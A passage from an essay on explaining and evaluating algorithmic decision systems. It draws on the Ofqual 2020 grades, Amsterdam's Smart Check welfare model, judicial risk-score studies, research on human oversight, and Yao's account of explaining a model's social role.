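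A better specification could have dealt with some of these problems. Ofqual might have chosen a different rule for small classes, limited how far a grade could fall, or made individual review easier. In its *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), Ofqual concluded that an appeals process had been essential for students whose grades the model might get wrong, because an appeal could bring in more evidence about them. The government reversed its policy before the process was used.

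FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* reports Ofqual's view that tweaks to the algorithm would not have made it any better. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" had been to believe that the public would ever accept the system, according to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*.

Unpopularity alone is weak evidence that a model is unfit. People who receive a lower grade than they expected will be unhappy with any system, and the teachers' grades had real faults. A more substantial objection is that students expect an examiner to judge their own work, and the model gave many of them a grade that depended on how other people at their school had done in earlier years. A student who had improved beyond any of her school's past results could do nothing about that. More years of data or a better formula would have made the predictions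 more accurate on average, but her grade would still have been a prediction about her school, divided up by rank. This makes the exam model the clearest of the three cases of a model given a role it should not have had, at least without a quick and easy way to correct it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of investigations. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports on a joint investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

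The city took more care than most. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, and entered the tool in a public register of government algorithms. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

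Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts check those it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
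| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The share of a group's applicants who are wrongly flagged equals the share who are flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. Both error rates can therefore be equal across groups only if the model flags both groups at the same rate. If one group did submit more faulty applications, equal flagging would miss a larger share of that group's faulty applications. The city had to choose which error rate to equalize, and it chose the share of applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

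To reduce the gap, the data scientists reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made serious errors and more weight to similar cases involving Western nationals. They did the opposite for cases with nothing to investigate. In tests, this nearly closed the gap between the nationality groups, though the difference between parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

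In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved attention. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

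The model's readable design did not prevent any of this. The city found the biases by having people check flagged applications and counting the mistakes for each group, and nobody could have worked out those counts from the 15 inputs and their effects. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the tool as out of use. Yet the September 2025 version of the entry still included assurances that the tool treated groups more equally than the existing process and chose cases better than staff did.

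The developers had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch left the threshold too low, and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not have explained why the bias reversed. Better labels might also have helped, since the city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating had been partly subjective. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another twelve months to improve the model.

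Other objections did not depend on how well the model performed. The Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city, persuaded officials to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 it asked them to end the experiment. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening every applicant with an algorithm was "disproportionate". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, questioned whether a government may judge people by data about other people's past behaviour. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought the money might have gone instead to staff who could talk to people in person.

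Supporters of the model reasonably replied that the city went back to a process with its own biases. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards the cancellation as a decision in favour of the existing process, although nobody presented it as one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold models to a higher standard than staff. Chen's question is a fair challenge to anyone who rejected Smart Check for bias alone, but a weaker one to the Participation Council. The Council had long called the existing process discriminatory and wanted the city to treat applicants with less suspicion, whether it used staff or software.

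### Flaws that recur

Three cases could be three accidents. Wang and colleagues argue that there is a pattern, at least for what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decides about that person on the strength of the prediction. They collected 47 examples and studied eight consequential ones, including the health-care model. They list seven flaws:

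| Flaw | An example from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who is about to leave because she is moving to another city will not stay because of extra tutoring |
| The target differs from what people care about | Courts want to predict crime, but developers have data on arrests |
| The training data do not match the place of use | In some places that use one pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
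| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137 |
| Adjusting the model cannot remove some differences between groups | If reoffending rates differ between groups, a score that means the same for both will produce unequal rates of false alarm |
| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | Defendants could not correct the data that COMPAS used about them |
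| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed early |

Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence of every flaw in each of the eight systems. In many cases the evidence is indirect and comes from similar systems or the researchers' own reasoning, partly because companies disclose little. They chose systems that had serious consequences and available documents. The pattern is therefore good evidence about high-stakes uses, but it doesn't show how common the flaws are among predictive models in general.

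Two of the three cases in this section do not fit their definition well. Ofqual's model estimated how students would have done in exams that never took place, and Smart Check assessed applications already submitted. Several of the flaws still appeared. Smart Check's training data did not match its use, and adjusting it for one group made matters worse for another. This suggests that some of the flaws come from judging individuals by statistics about others, whether or not the judgment concerns the future.

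Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and deployers should have to justify predictive optimization before using it, rather than civil society having to prove harm each time. Their 2023 draft calls it "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 version makes the narrower claim that it fails on its own terms. The narrower claim is easier to defend because it requires showing only that these systems fall short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. But it mainly concerns systems that fail to achieve their purpose, and applies less to a model that does everything its developers promise and is still unfit for its role.

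An example from Wang and colleagues shows how a model could work as designed and still be unfit for its role. In the fictional state of West Dakota, teenagers can get a driving licence at any age if a model predicts that they are unlikely to crash. The example includes many problems, such as families moving to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and most of these would matter less if the model were better. But even with perfect predictions, parents could not know in advance when a child would be allowed to drive, so they could not plan around it. An age limit of 16 is much cruder, but everybody knows what it requires.

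### Are these only badly written specifications?

Someone who puts more trust in explanations of the mechanism could reply that all these failures come from specifying the wrong thing. The hospitals' developer should have specified health, Ofqual should have specified fairness to each student, and Amsterdam should have specified a higher threshold and a broader test for bias. With the right specification, working as designed and being fit for the role would be the same thing, and anyone who understood the model well enough could check both at once.

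The health-care case gives this reply considerable support, since changing the model's target removed 84% of the measured bias. In Amsterdam, though, much of what the specification lacked was knowledge that nobody had before the pilot. The corrected model met the city's chosen fairness standard on earlier applications but failed it on live ones. A developer can specify that the model must be fair to future applicants, but cannot check this by reading the model, because it depends on who applies. The city also had to make a political choice about which kind of fairness it wanted, and writing that choice down precisely did not make people agree with it.

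The exam grades create a deeper problem for the reply. If Ofqual had written the students' expectation into the specification, each grade would have had to reflect the student's own work. No model could have met that requirement with the past results, rankings and teachers' estimates that Ofqual had. The specification would have been good, and the correct response would have been to build no model. Checklists for responsible AI seldom lead to that answer. Coston and colleagues point out that these checklists tend to cover whether a team has completed every step before release, which assumes there will be a release.

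One can always defend the reply by adding more to the specification, such as who may appeal, what happens to someone wrongly flagged, and whether the people affected accept the arrangement. But these requirements apply to the decision procedure, and an expert could know every parameter of the model without knowing whether the deployer meets them. De Zwart's suggestion to Amsterdam illustrates the difference. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The same kind of model could do that job and might make just as many mistakes, but a person it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

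## How much does a model's output change what people decide?

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how staff respond to it. Measuring their response requires comparing the decisions they make about the same cases when they see different outputs. The output's influence is the size of the difference between those decisions.

For a model that either flags an application or doesn't, and an office that either refuses or pays, the measure is:

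influence = E[decision | output set to "flag"] − E[decision | output set to "no flag"]

A refusal counts as 1 and a payment as 0. E means the average, so each term is a refusal rate. "Set to" means chance, rather than the model, determines which output the staff see. Without that step, the comparison would mislead. Suppose an office refuses 45% of the applications its model flags and 12% of the rest. Much of that gap might exist even if nobody saw the flags, because a reasonably good model flags applications with more problems.

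Suppose a northern and a southern office in the same country use an identical model. In both, an investigator reads every file, and some files have a flag at the top. Each office runs a trial on copies of the same 1,000 closed files. A computer flags 500 of them at random and leaves the other 500 unflagged. The trial uses closed files so that no applicant loses money because of a random flag.

| | Refused without a flag | Refused with a flag | Influence |
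|---|---|---|---|
| Northern office | 90 of 500 (18%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 2 points |
| Southern office | 90 of 500 (18%) | 390 of 500 (78%) | 60 points |

For any given application, every explanation of the model is the same in both offices, including the weights, Shapley values and counterfactuals. But in the north the flag hardly affects decisions, and the ten extra refusals in 500 could be chance. In the south it changes the outcome for at least 60 files in every 100. To understand a refusal there, an applicant would need to know why the investigators defer to the flag. Perhaps they have four minutes for each file, or a manager who questions anyone who pays a flagged claim.

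An average can also hide a model's influence on individual decisions. If one investigator refuses more often on seeing a flag, and a colleague who distrusts the model refuses less often, the two effects could cancel out. The office would then measure no average influence, even though many applicants' results still depended on the flag.

### Judges who receive risk scores

Much of the field evidence comes from American courts, where judges often receive a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending but make the decision themselves. In 2002 Virginia introduced such a score statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state set a cutoff to identify the lowest-risk quarter and recommended alternatives such as probation for that group.

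*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups were nearly alike, except that only those below the cutoff had the recommendation, so the recommendation probably caused any sudden change in sentences at that point. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

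The score had this influence even though it predicted reoffending only slightly better than guessing. In their appendix, Stevenson and Doleac put its accuracy at 0.579, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A more elaborate model they built reached only 0.591.

Judges followed the score selectively. They accepted 44% of the recommendations for an alternative to jail or prison, and they tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though youth raised the score. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison as an adult added nine. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed every recommendation, the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. Judges have to consider how much blame a 19-year-old deserves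 as well as the risk of reoffending, though anyone who thinks a sentence should depend only on that risk will regard this leniency as a mistake.

Virginia adopted the score hoping to send fewer nonviolent offenders to jail and prison. Judges became more lenient with low scorers but harsher with high scorers, and the overall incarceration rate did not change. In the published 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety either. A score can therefore change many individual sentences without achieving what the state adopted it to do.

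After Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter, even though a high score could only extend the recommended range of sentences upwards. This effect would have been hard to predict from the points on the worksheet. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame, because a judge who had given a lenient sentence could cite the score if the person offended again. Several judges suggested this explanation to them in interviews.

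Randomised trials give firmer evidence. A court can hardly show judges false scores about real people, so researchers usually randomise whether the judge sees the genuine one. This measures the effect of having the output compared with having nothing. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either requires cash bail or releases the person on a signature, without a deposit. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrested person on age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not receive it. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give work out as follows:

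| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | +8 points |
| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) | −3 points |

Seeing the recommendation made decision-makers more likely to follow it, whether it was for or against requiring bail. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of people who had to pay bail stayed at about a quarter. Anyone looking only at that figure would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

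The trial also shows that how often an agency's staff agree with a model is a poor measure of how much the model influences them. Judges who had not seen the recommendation still matched it in 69.9% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judges also made wrong decisions at the same rate with and without the recommendations. Following the tool automatically would have been worse than letting the judges decide, partly because it would have required bail from more people who would not have offended anyway.

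*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of the same tool in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Utah's judges made this decision from paper files, without a hearing. The paper's figures imply that, where the tool recommended release, judges required cash bail in about 80% of cases when they had not seen the recommendation and 72% when they had. Where it recommended against release, the rates were about 85% and 84%. The tool therefore influenced Utah's judges almost entirely towards leniency, and they still usually overruled its recommendations to release. In Dane County, by contrast, the judges were more lenient than the tool.

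The scores come from the same nine facts in both states, so an explanation of someone's score would be the same in Utah as in Wisconsin. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the invented northern and southern offices, because each place has its own laws, judges and formula for turning scores into recommendations. But it does show that the invented case is plausible.

A model's influence on decisions can also fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) reports that when a large Texas county introduced risk scores, pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and release without a financial bond rose by 6.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Virginia's judges also seemed to rely on their score less over time. A deployer that measured influence in the first month could be badly wrong about it a year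 later, even if the model hadn't changed.

### Do explanations help people use the output well?

Designers of explainable AI have often hoped that people who can see how a model works will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this hope with 3,800 participants in four experiments, in which they estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Its predictions were identical in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

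People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, which suggests that they understood it. They did not follow it any more closely than other participants did, although its estimates were better than their own. The model priced the last two apartments in the test, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, much too high. Participants who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than those who could not.

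Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout of the apartments. When they added a note pointing out the unusual features in a later experiment, the disadvantage nearly disappeared. People also corrected the model better when they made their own estimate before seeing it. Both remedies direct attention to the case instead of adding detail about the model. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms without help.

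These experiments predate today's language models, but later research had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on average.

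Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one group of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI identified birds with 73% accuracy, people with 81%, and the two together with 90%. For fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored only 55%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, adding a human reviewer will lower accuracy in more and more tasks as models improve, though there may still be other good reasons to have one.

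Explanations in ordinary sentences might work better than a list of weights, but the evidence at the end of 2026 is still mixed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that such explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when participants received a single piece of combined advice and 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken into its parts. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be chance. The improvement must therefore have come from people accepting correct advice more often. In a benefits office, that would help investigators catch false claims, but it would not help an honest applicant whom the model had wrongly flagged.

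*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes earlier findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting, with some explanations helping people use AI support efficiently and others making them follow bad advice. One idea the paper studies is having the model explain both why it reached a verdict and why it is unsure of it.

An explanation can also influence decisions itself. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study in which 1,277 people used explanations from language models to judge whether a person or an AI had written various texts. In a pilot, explanations from models trained with some methods had seemed to favour the answer that a person wrote the text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) separates how often people follow an AI from how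 often they are right, because the researchers expected persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often but be right less often. An office could measure an explanation's influence with the formula above by randomising the explanation instead of the flag. If refusals rose when investigators saw a fluent explanation beside the same score, the explanation would be affecting their decisions.

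### Can human oversight be real?

Governments often answer worries about a model by requiring that a person make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, policies and guides from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stress that staff must have discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. (Some legal tests come closer to measuring influence, such as whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score.)

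Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having somebody approve each output without much thought. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges who depart from risk scores frequently do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Policies that call for meaningful oversight rely on explanations to help, but Green cites experiments like the one with the apartments to show that they may not.

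Green also objects that when policymakers assume a person will catch a model's mistakes, an agency can defend a poor model by pointing to that person, and can blame the same person when something goes wrong. Detroit police, for example, arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief attributed the arrest to "sloppy investigative work", although the investigators had not chosen to buy the system and, by the chief's own account, it was wrong about 96% of the time.

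The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how confused the idea of oversight can become. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score, which means the score had made no difference. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence cannot improve one either, so there would be no reason to use it.

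Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures show what happens when organisations oversee models badly. The benefits office could require its investigator to give written reasons for following a flag as well as for overruling it, give him time to phone the applicant, and train him on cases where the model was wrong. It could also hide the score until he had formed his own view, which helped people spot the overpriced apartments. Green acknowledges that this last method shows promise, and cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

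Green still doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to automated systems but does not remove it. Agencies usually buy a model because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one unaided. The hotel-review result supports Green, while the bird result supports the defenders. Oversight is most likely to work where staff have information that the model lacks, as when the benefits investigator reads a tenancy agreement that the model never received.

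An office can test whether it has achieved this. It could take closed files in which later checks established whether the claim was honest, and measure how much a flag raised the refusal rate for honest and false claims separately. If a flag raised refusals by 60 percentage points in both groups, the investigators would be passing the model's mistakes on to applicants. If it raised them by 60 points for false claims and 5 for honest ones, they would be catching most of the mistakes. A written policy is a poor substitute for such a test. Herrmann (2026) observes in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that management's rules only partly determine what people in an organisation do, and that much depends on habits that develop among colleagues.

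Green proposes that an agency justify a model in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public be able to review and approve the justification. He does not want to abolish human oversight or ban models from government. The defenders could accept his proposal without giving up their view, since an agency with well-trained staff and enough time should be able to produce the evidence.

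### Agents that act without a person in between

Some models, called AI agents, can now carry out decisions themselves by taking actions such as sending messages or making payments. Suppose the benefits office replaces its investigators with an agent that reads each file, writes to the applicant about anything unclear, and pays or refuses. The office then refuses whenever the agent's final output is "refuse" and never when it is "pay", so the formula gives 1 − 0, an influence of 100 points, and no trial is needed.

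In this office, explaining why the agent produced its final output also explains why the applicant was turned down, at least until she appeals. Understanding the mechanism therefore matters more than it did when an investigator stood between the output and the decision. She still wouldn't learn from it why the office let an agent refuse emergency grants, or why it gave her only three days to answer the agent's letter.

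Measuring influence is still useful for the steps before the refusal. The agent may have searched a database, misread a bank statement and made a note that affected everything it did afterwards. The office can run the agent many times on a copy of the file, with and without the note, and compare the refusal rates. The same experiment would be harder with a human investigator, who would remember the file.

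Many organisations will keep a supervisor who approves what the agent proposes. If she has to review 300 refusals an hour, the influence of the agent's output will probably still be close to 100 points. The office could test this by adding copies of closed cases to her queue, some with the wrong result, and counting how many she sends back.

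## What would count as explaining a model's social role?

Once an office has measured how much its model's output changes decisions, it still has to tell the refused applicant why a model holds that position at all. Yao calls the answer a role-explanation, meaning an account that places a model in its social context in order to justify its use. (Whether such an account explains anything or only justifies is a separate dispute.)

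### Yao's four kinds of explanation

Yao thinks people in explainable AI use one word for several different things, and sorts them along two axes. One axis runs from the mechanistic to the social, or from what happens inside a model to the people around it. The other runs from the particular to the general. Together they give four kinds of explanation:

| | Particular | General |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Diagnostic: what in the model produced this output | Expectation: how the model tends to behave |
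| Social | Explication: what helps this person understand the output | Role: why it is acceptable to use the model here |

At the benefits office, a diagnostic explanation would trace the applicant's score of 0.62 to her changes of address and uneven income. An expectation explanation would show the head of the office that a shared address never changes whether the three-fact model flags someone at the current threshold. Explication would give the applicant the reasons for her score in a letter she could understand. A role-explanation would explain to her why the office uses a model to sort applications for emergency money.

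Following Woodward's account of causes, Yao argues that each kind of explanation shows people a different place to intervene. Someone who wants a different output would work on the trained model, and someone who wants a general guarantee would work on its architecture. If the applicant doesn't understand her letter, the office should rewrite it. If the model is poorly suited to its position, the office might instead put people in control of it, write operating procedures or ask for regulation. Some purposes require two kinds of explanation. For example, to find out who is to blame for a bad outcome, people need both a diagnosis of the error and an account of the setting in which the model was used.

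The four kinds of explanation also need different tests. Explication succeeds if the person understands it, but she might understand a letter that misdescribes the model, so somebody has to check the letter's accuracy separately. Yao recommends calling methods that expose a model's workings "AI Model Diagnostics", so that people don't give them more authority than they deserve.

The social half of the scheme builds on the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr held that an information-processing system needs to be described at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. One of his examples was a cash register. The problem is adding prices, the procedure might be to add the last column first and carry the one, and the physical material could be gears or a chip. For an AI model, Yao takes the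 three levels to be its task, its architecture, and its particular settings and hardware.

Few people would want more than a description at these three levels for a computer-controlled character in a game. But a model that affects people's lives also has a position among them, so Yao adds a fourth, social level. At this level, we can ask whether a model that is "functioning as designed" can also "satisfactorily play the role we cast it in".

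### What the kinds need from each other

Yao argues that none of the four kinds can replace the others, although some depend on others. A clear letter to the applicant has to match what the model computed, so explication needs an accurate diagnosis. Even a readable model with guaranteed limits needs diagnostic checks in case the software has a fault. Judging whether a model suits its role may require the people who work with it to understand it and know how it generally behaves. But the office could have all of this and still not have explained the model's role.

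Yao illustrates this with a wrong prescription. Learning that a doctor wrote it does not explain the mistake, because the doctor may have misjudged the case or a diagnostic instrument may have failed. But whether this person should have been prescribing at all depends on whether they trained as a doctor or pharmacologist, and the condition of the instrument is irrelevant to that question.

Yao's other analogy is an air-crash inquiry. Investigators first recover the flight recorder, or black box. It records the plane's state shortly before the accident, but the cause may lie with the pilots, the maintenance crew or the rules on flight paths. Investigators also use the final report to recommend changes, reassure the public and address the concerns of bereaved families.

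The second analogy combines two questions that should be kept separate, what caused the crash and what the airline owes the families. A maintenance error is a cause of the crash, just as an engine failure is, though it happens earlier, and investigators look for both in much the same way. No list of causes would settle what the airline owes the families. The prescription is a better guide to explaining a model's social role, because a person's training bears on whether she may prescribe but doesn't explain any particular prescription.

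### Is a social level necessary?

O'Hara's point, which Yao adopts, is that administrators decide and models do not. This is a good reason to look outside the model, but it also casts some doubt on talk of the model's "role". The head of the benefits office chose the model, its target and its threshold. An explanation of the model's role that left out these choices would make the role seem to have arisen on its own, so the explanation has to include the people who assigned the role.

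Craver's 2001 work on role functions offers a way to explain a model's role by its place in a larger system, without mentioning norms. Craver points out that we can explain a heart's pumping by its chambers and valves, or by what the pumping contributes to blood circulation. Craver calls the second kind of explanation contextual. In the same way, the benefits model contributes to the office's procedure by sending some files to investigators and the rest to clerks, and a trial could measure how much difference that makes. This explains the model's causal role well, but it takes the procedure for granted, and would be the same even if the office had no right to run it.

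The philosopher Carlos Zednik also applies Marr's three levels to explainable AI, but doesn't add a fourth. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), Zednik puts both what a system does and why it does it at Marr's top level, and answers the "why" by looking at the system's environment. Marr's example is a cash register, which adds because addition fits how shopping works. Two items cost the same whichever the cashier rings up first, and buying nothing costs nothing. Similarly, the benefits model counts missed appointments because of what past investigators found.

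Zednik's scheme is simpler than Yao's and covers much of what people mean by context. It does not address whether the office should act on the patterns the model has found. We could stretch "environment" to include what applicants expect of the office, but somebody would still have to judge which expectations are reasonable.

A social role also differs from Marr's levels. We can tell which problem a cash register solves once we know the procedure inside it, but we can't tell a model's role from its task. Two offices could use an identical model of household income, one to choose homes for a fraud visit and the other to choose homes for an offer of help. The two copies would match at all three of Marr's levels. Their roles come from how people use them, so calling the role a higher level of the same system is a little misleading. However we draw the levels, whether a model works as designed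 is a separate question from whether it suits its role.

In *The Ethical Gravity Thesis* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Colin Klein use Marr's levels to locate ethical problems and argue that lower levels inherit the problems of higher ones. If a task is objectionable in itself, no choice of algorithm or hardware will remove the objection, although a bad choice can add new problems. If that is right, an office should ask whether to give a model the task before it compares models. The thesis would need qualifying if it were extended to social roles, because an objection to using the income model for fraud visits would not apply to the office that uses it to offer help.

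### Explaining outputs by social structure

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) later proposed another kind of explanation in *Beyond Model Interpretability*. A socio-structural explanation accounts for a model's outputs by pointing to the institutions, norms and inequalities around it.

They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides before the exam that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes a thoughtful and original paper and gets the A. The quality of her paper does not fully explain this, since several students could have written excellent papers and only one could have received an A. Mary got it because her paper was the best and the teacher had allowed only one A.

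The benefits office works a little like this class, because its threshold depends on how many files the investigators can read. If the office hired more investigators and lowered the threshold to match, it would start flagging some people whose forms had not changed. An applicant who wants to know why the office flagged her therefore needs to hear about its staffing as well as her own file.

Smart and Kasirzadeh take their idea of structure partly from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who compares three explanations of why women are economically worse off than men. One is that women have less of some natural ability, and another is that women choose children over well-paid careers. The structural explanation is that women live in an economic system whose institutions, norms and power relations put them at a disadvantage. On this view, people's positions in a network of social relationships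 affect which options they have and what they give up by choosing each one. A woman may really have chosen to leave her job, but the structure helps explain why that was the sensible choice for her household.

Smart and Kasirzadeh then invent a hiring model that keeps recommending men for executive posts at a technology company. According to a SHAP explanation, one man's ten years of leadership in the industry added 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years added 0.2 to hers. Auditors then find that 85% of the executives in the training data were men, and that the model subtracts 0.1 per year for career gaps longer than six months. Among the candidates, 40% of the women had such gaps, averaging two and a half years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps averaged one year.

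The average penalty is therefore about 0.10 across all the women and 0.01 across all the men. The rule is the same for everyone, but the penalty is ten times larger for women because more of them take career breaks, which in the example reflects an expectation that women will look after children. Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest that the company could cap the credit for continuous experience, add successful executives with career gaps to the training data, or have a person review anyone whom the model ranks lower mainly because of a gap.

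Some parts of such an explanation are easier to test than others. The auditors can count career gaps and rerun the model without the penalty. They would find it much harder to show how far the result reflects decades of exclusion across the industry. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that rigorous explanations of this kind require sociological expertise and are not useful in every case.

A socio-structural explanation covers why a model produces the outputs it does, while a role-explanation covers why the model has its role in the decision. For example, unequal access to care helps explain why the health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied underestimated Black patients' needs, but it doesn't explain why hospitals use a model to choose patients for extra care. If the hiring model began recommending women as often as men, there would be no disparity left to explain, but a candidate could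 still object to a company using software to rank its future executives. Each explanation can still affect the other. A company that learned why its model penalised women would have a reason to reconsider what it lets the model do.

### Where do a role's expectations come from?

A role's expectations are seldom explicit, as Yao concedes, so somebody has to find them out before judging whether a model suits the role. One way is to survey people. Yao mentions the Moral Machine experiment, in which people all over the world chose online whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A survey like this can show what most people prefer, but not whether they are right, and it may give little weight to the few people with the most at stake.

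In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard for an AI system should be the norms appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than preferences. They argue that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those norms. The benefits office would then have to negotiate the model's job description with applicants and investigators instead of writing it alone. That would stop the deployer from judging its model only by standards it had set itself, but people may fail to agree. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council objected to screening every welfare applicant with an algorithm, and a better description of the model's duties would not have resolved that objection.

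In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues start from the fact that different human relationships have different norms about hierarchy, care and exchange. An employer may give an employee orders, for instance, but not the reverse. They examine which of these norms should carry over when an AI system acts as a tutor, an assistant or a mental-health provider. They point out that such systems don't get tired or have conscious experience, and that such differences may affect whether an AI can do what a relationship requires. A model wouldn't need the limit on working hours that a clerk does, and it might never be able to give an applicant the sympathy she wants.

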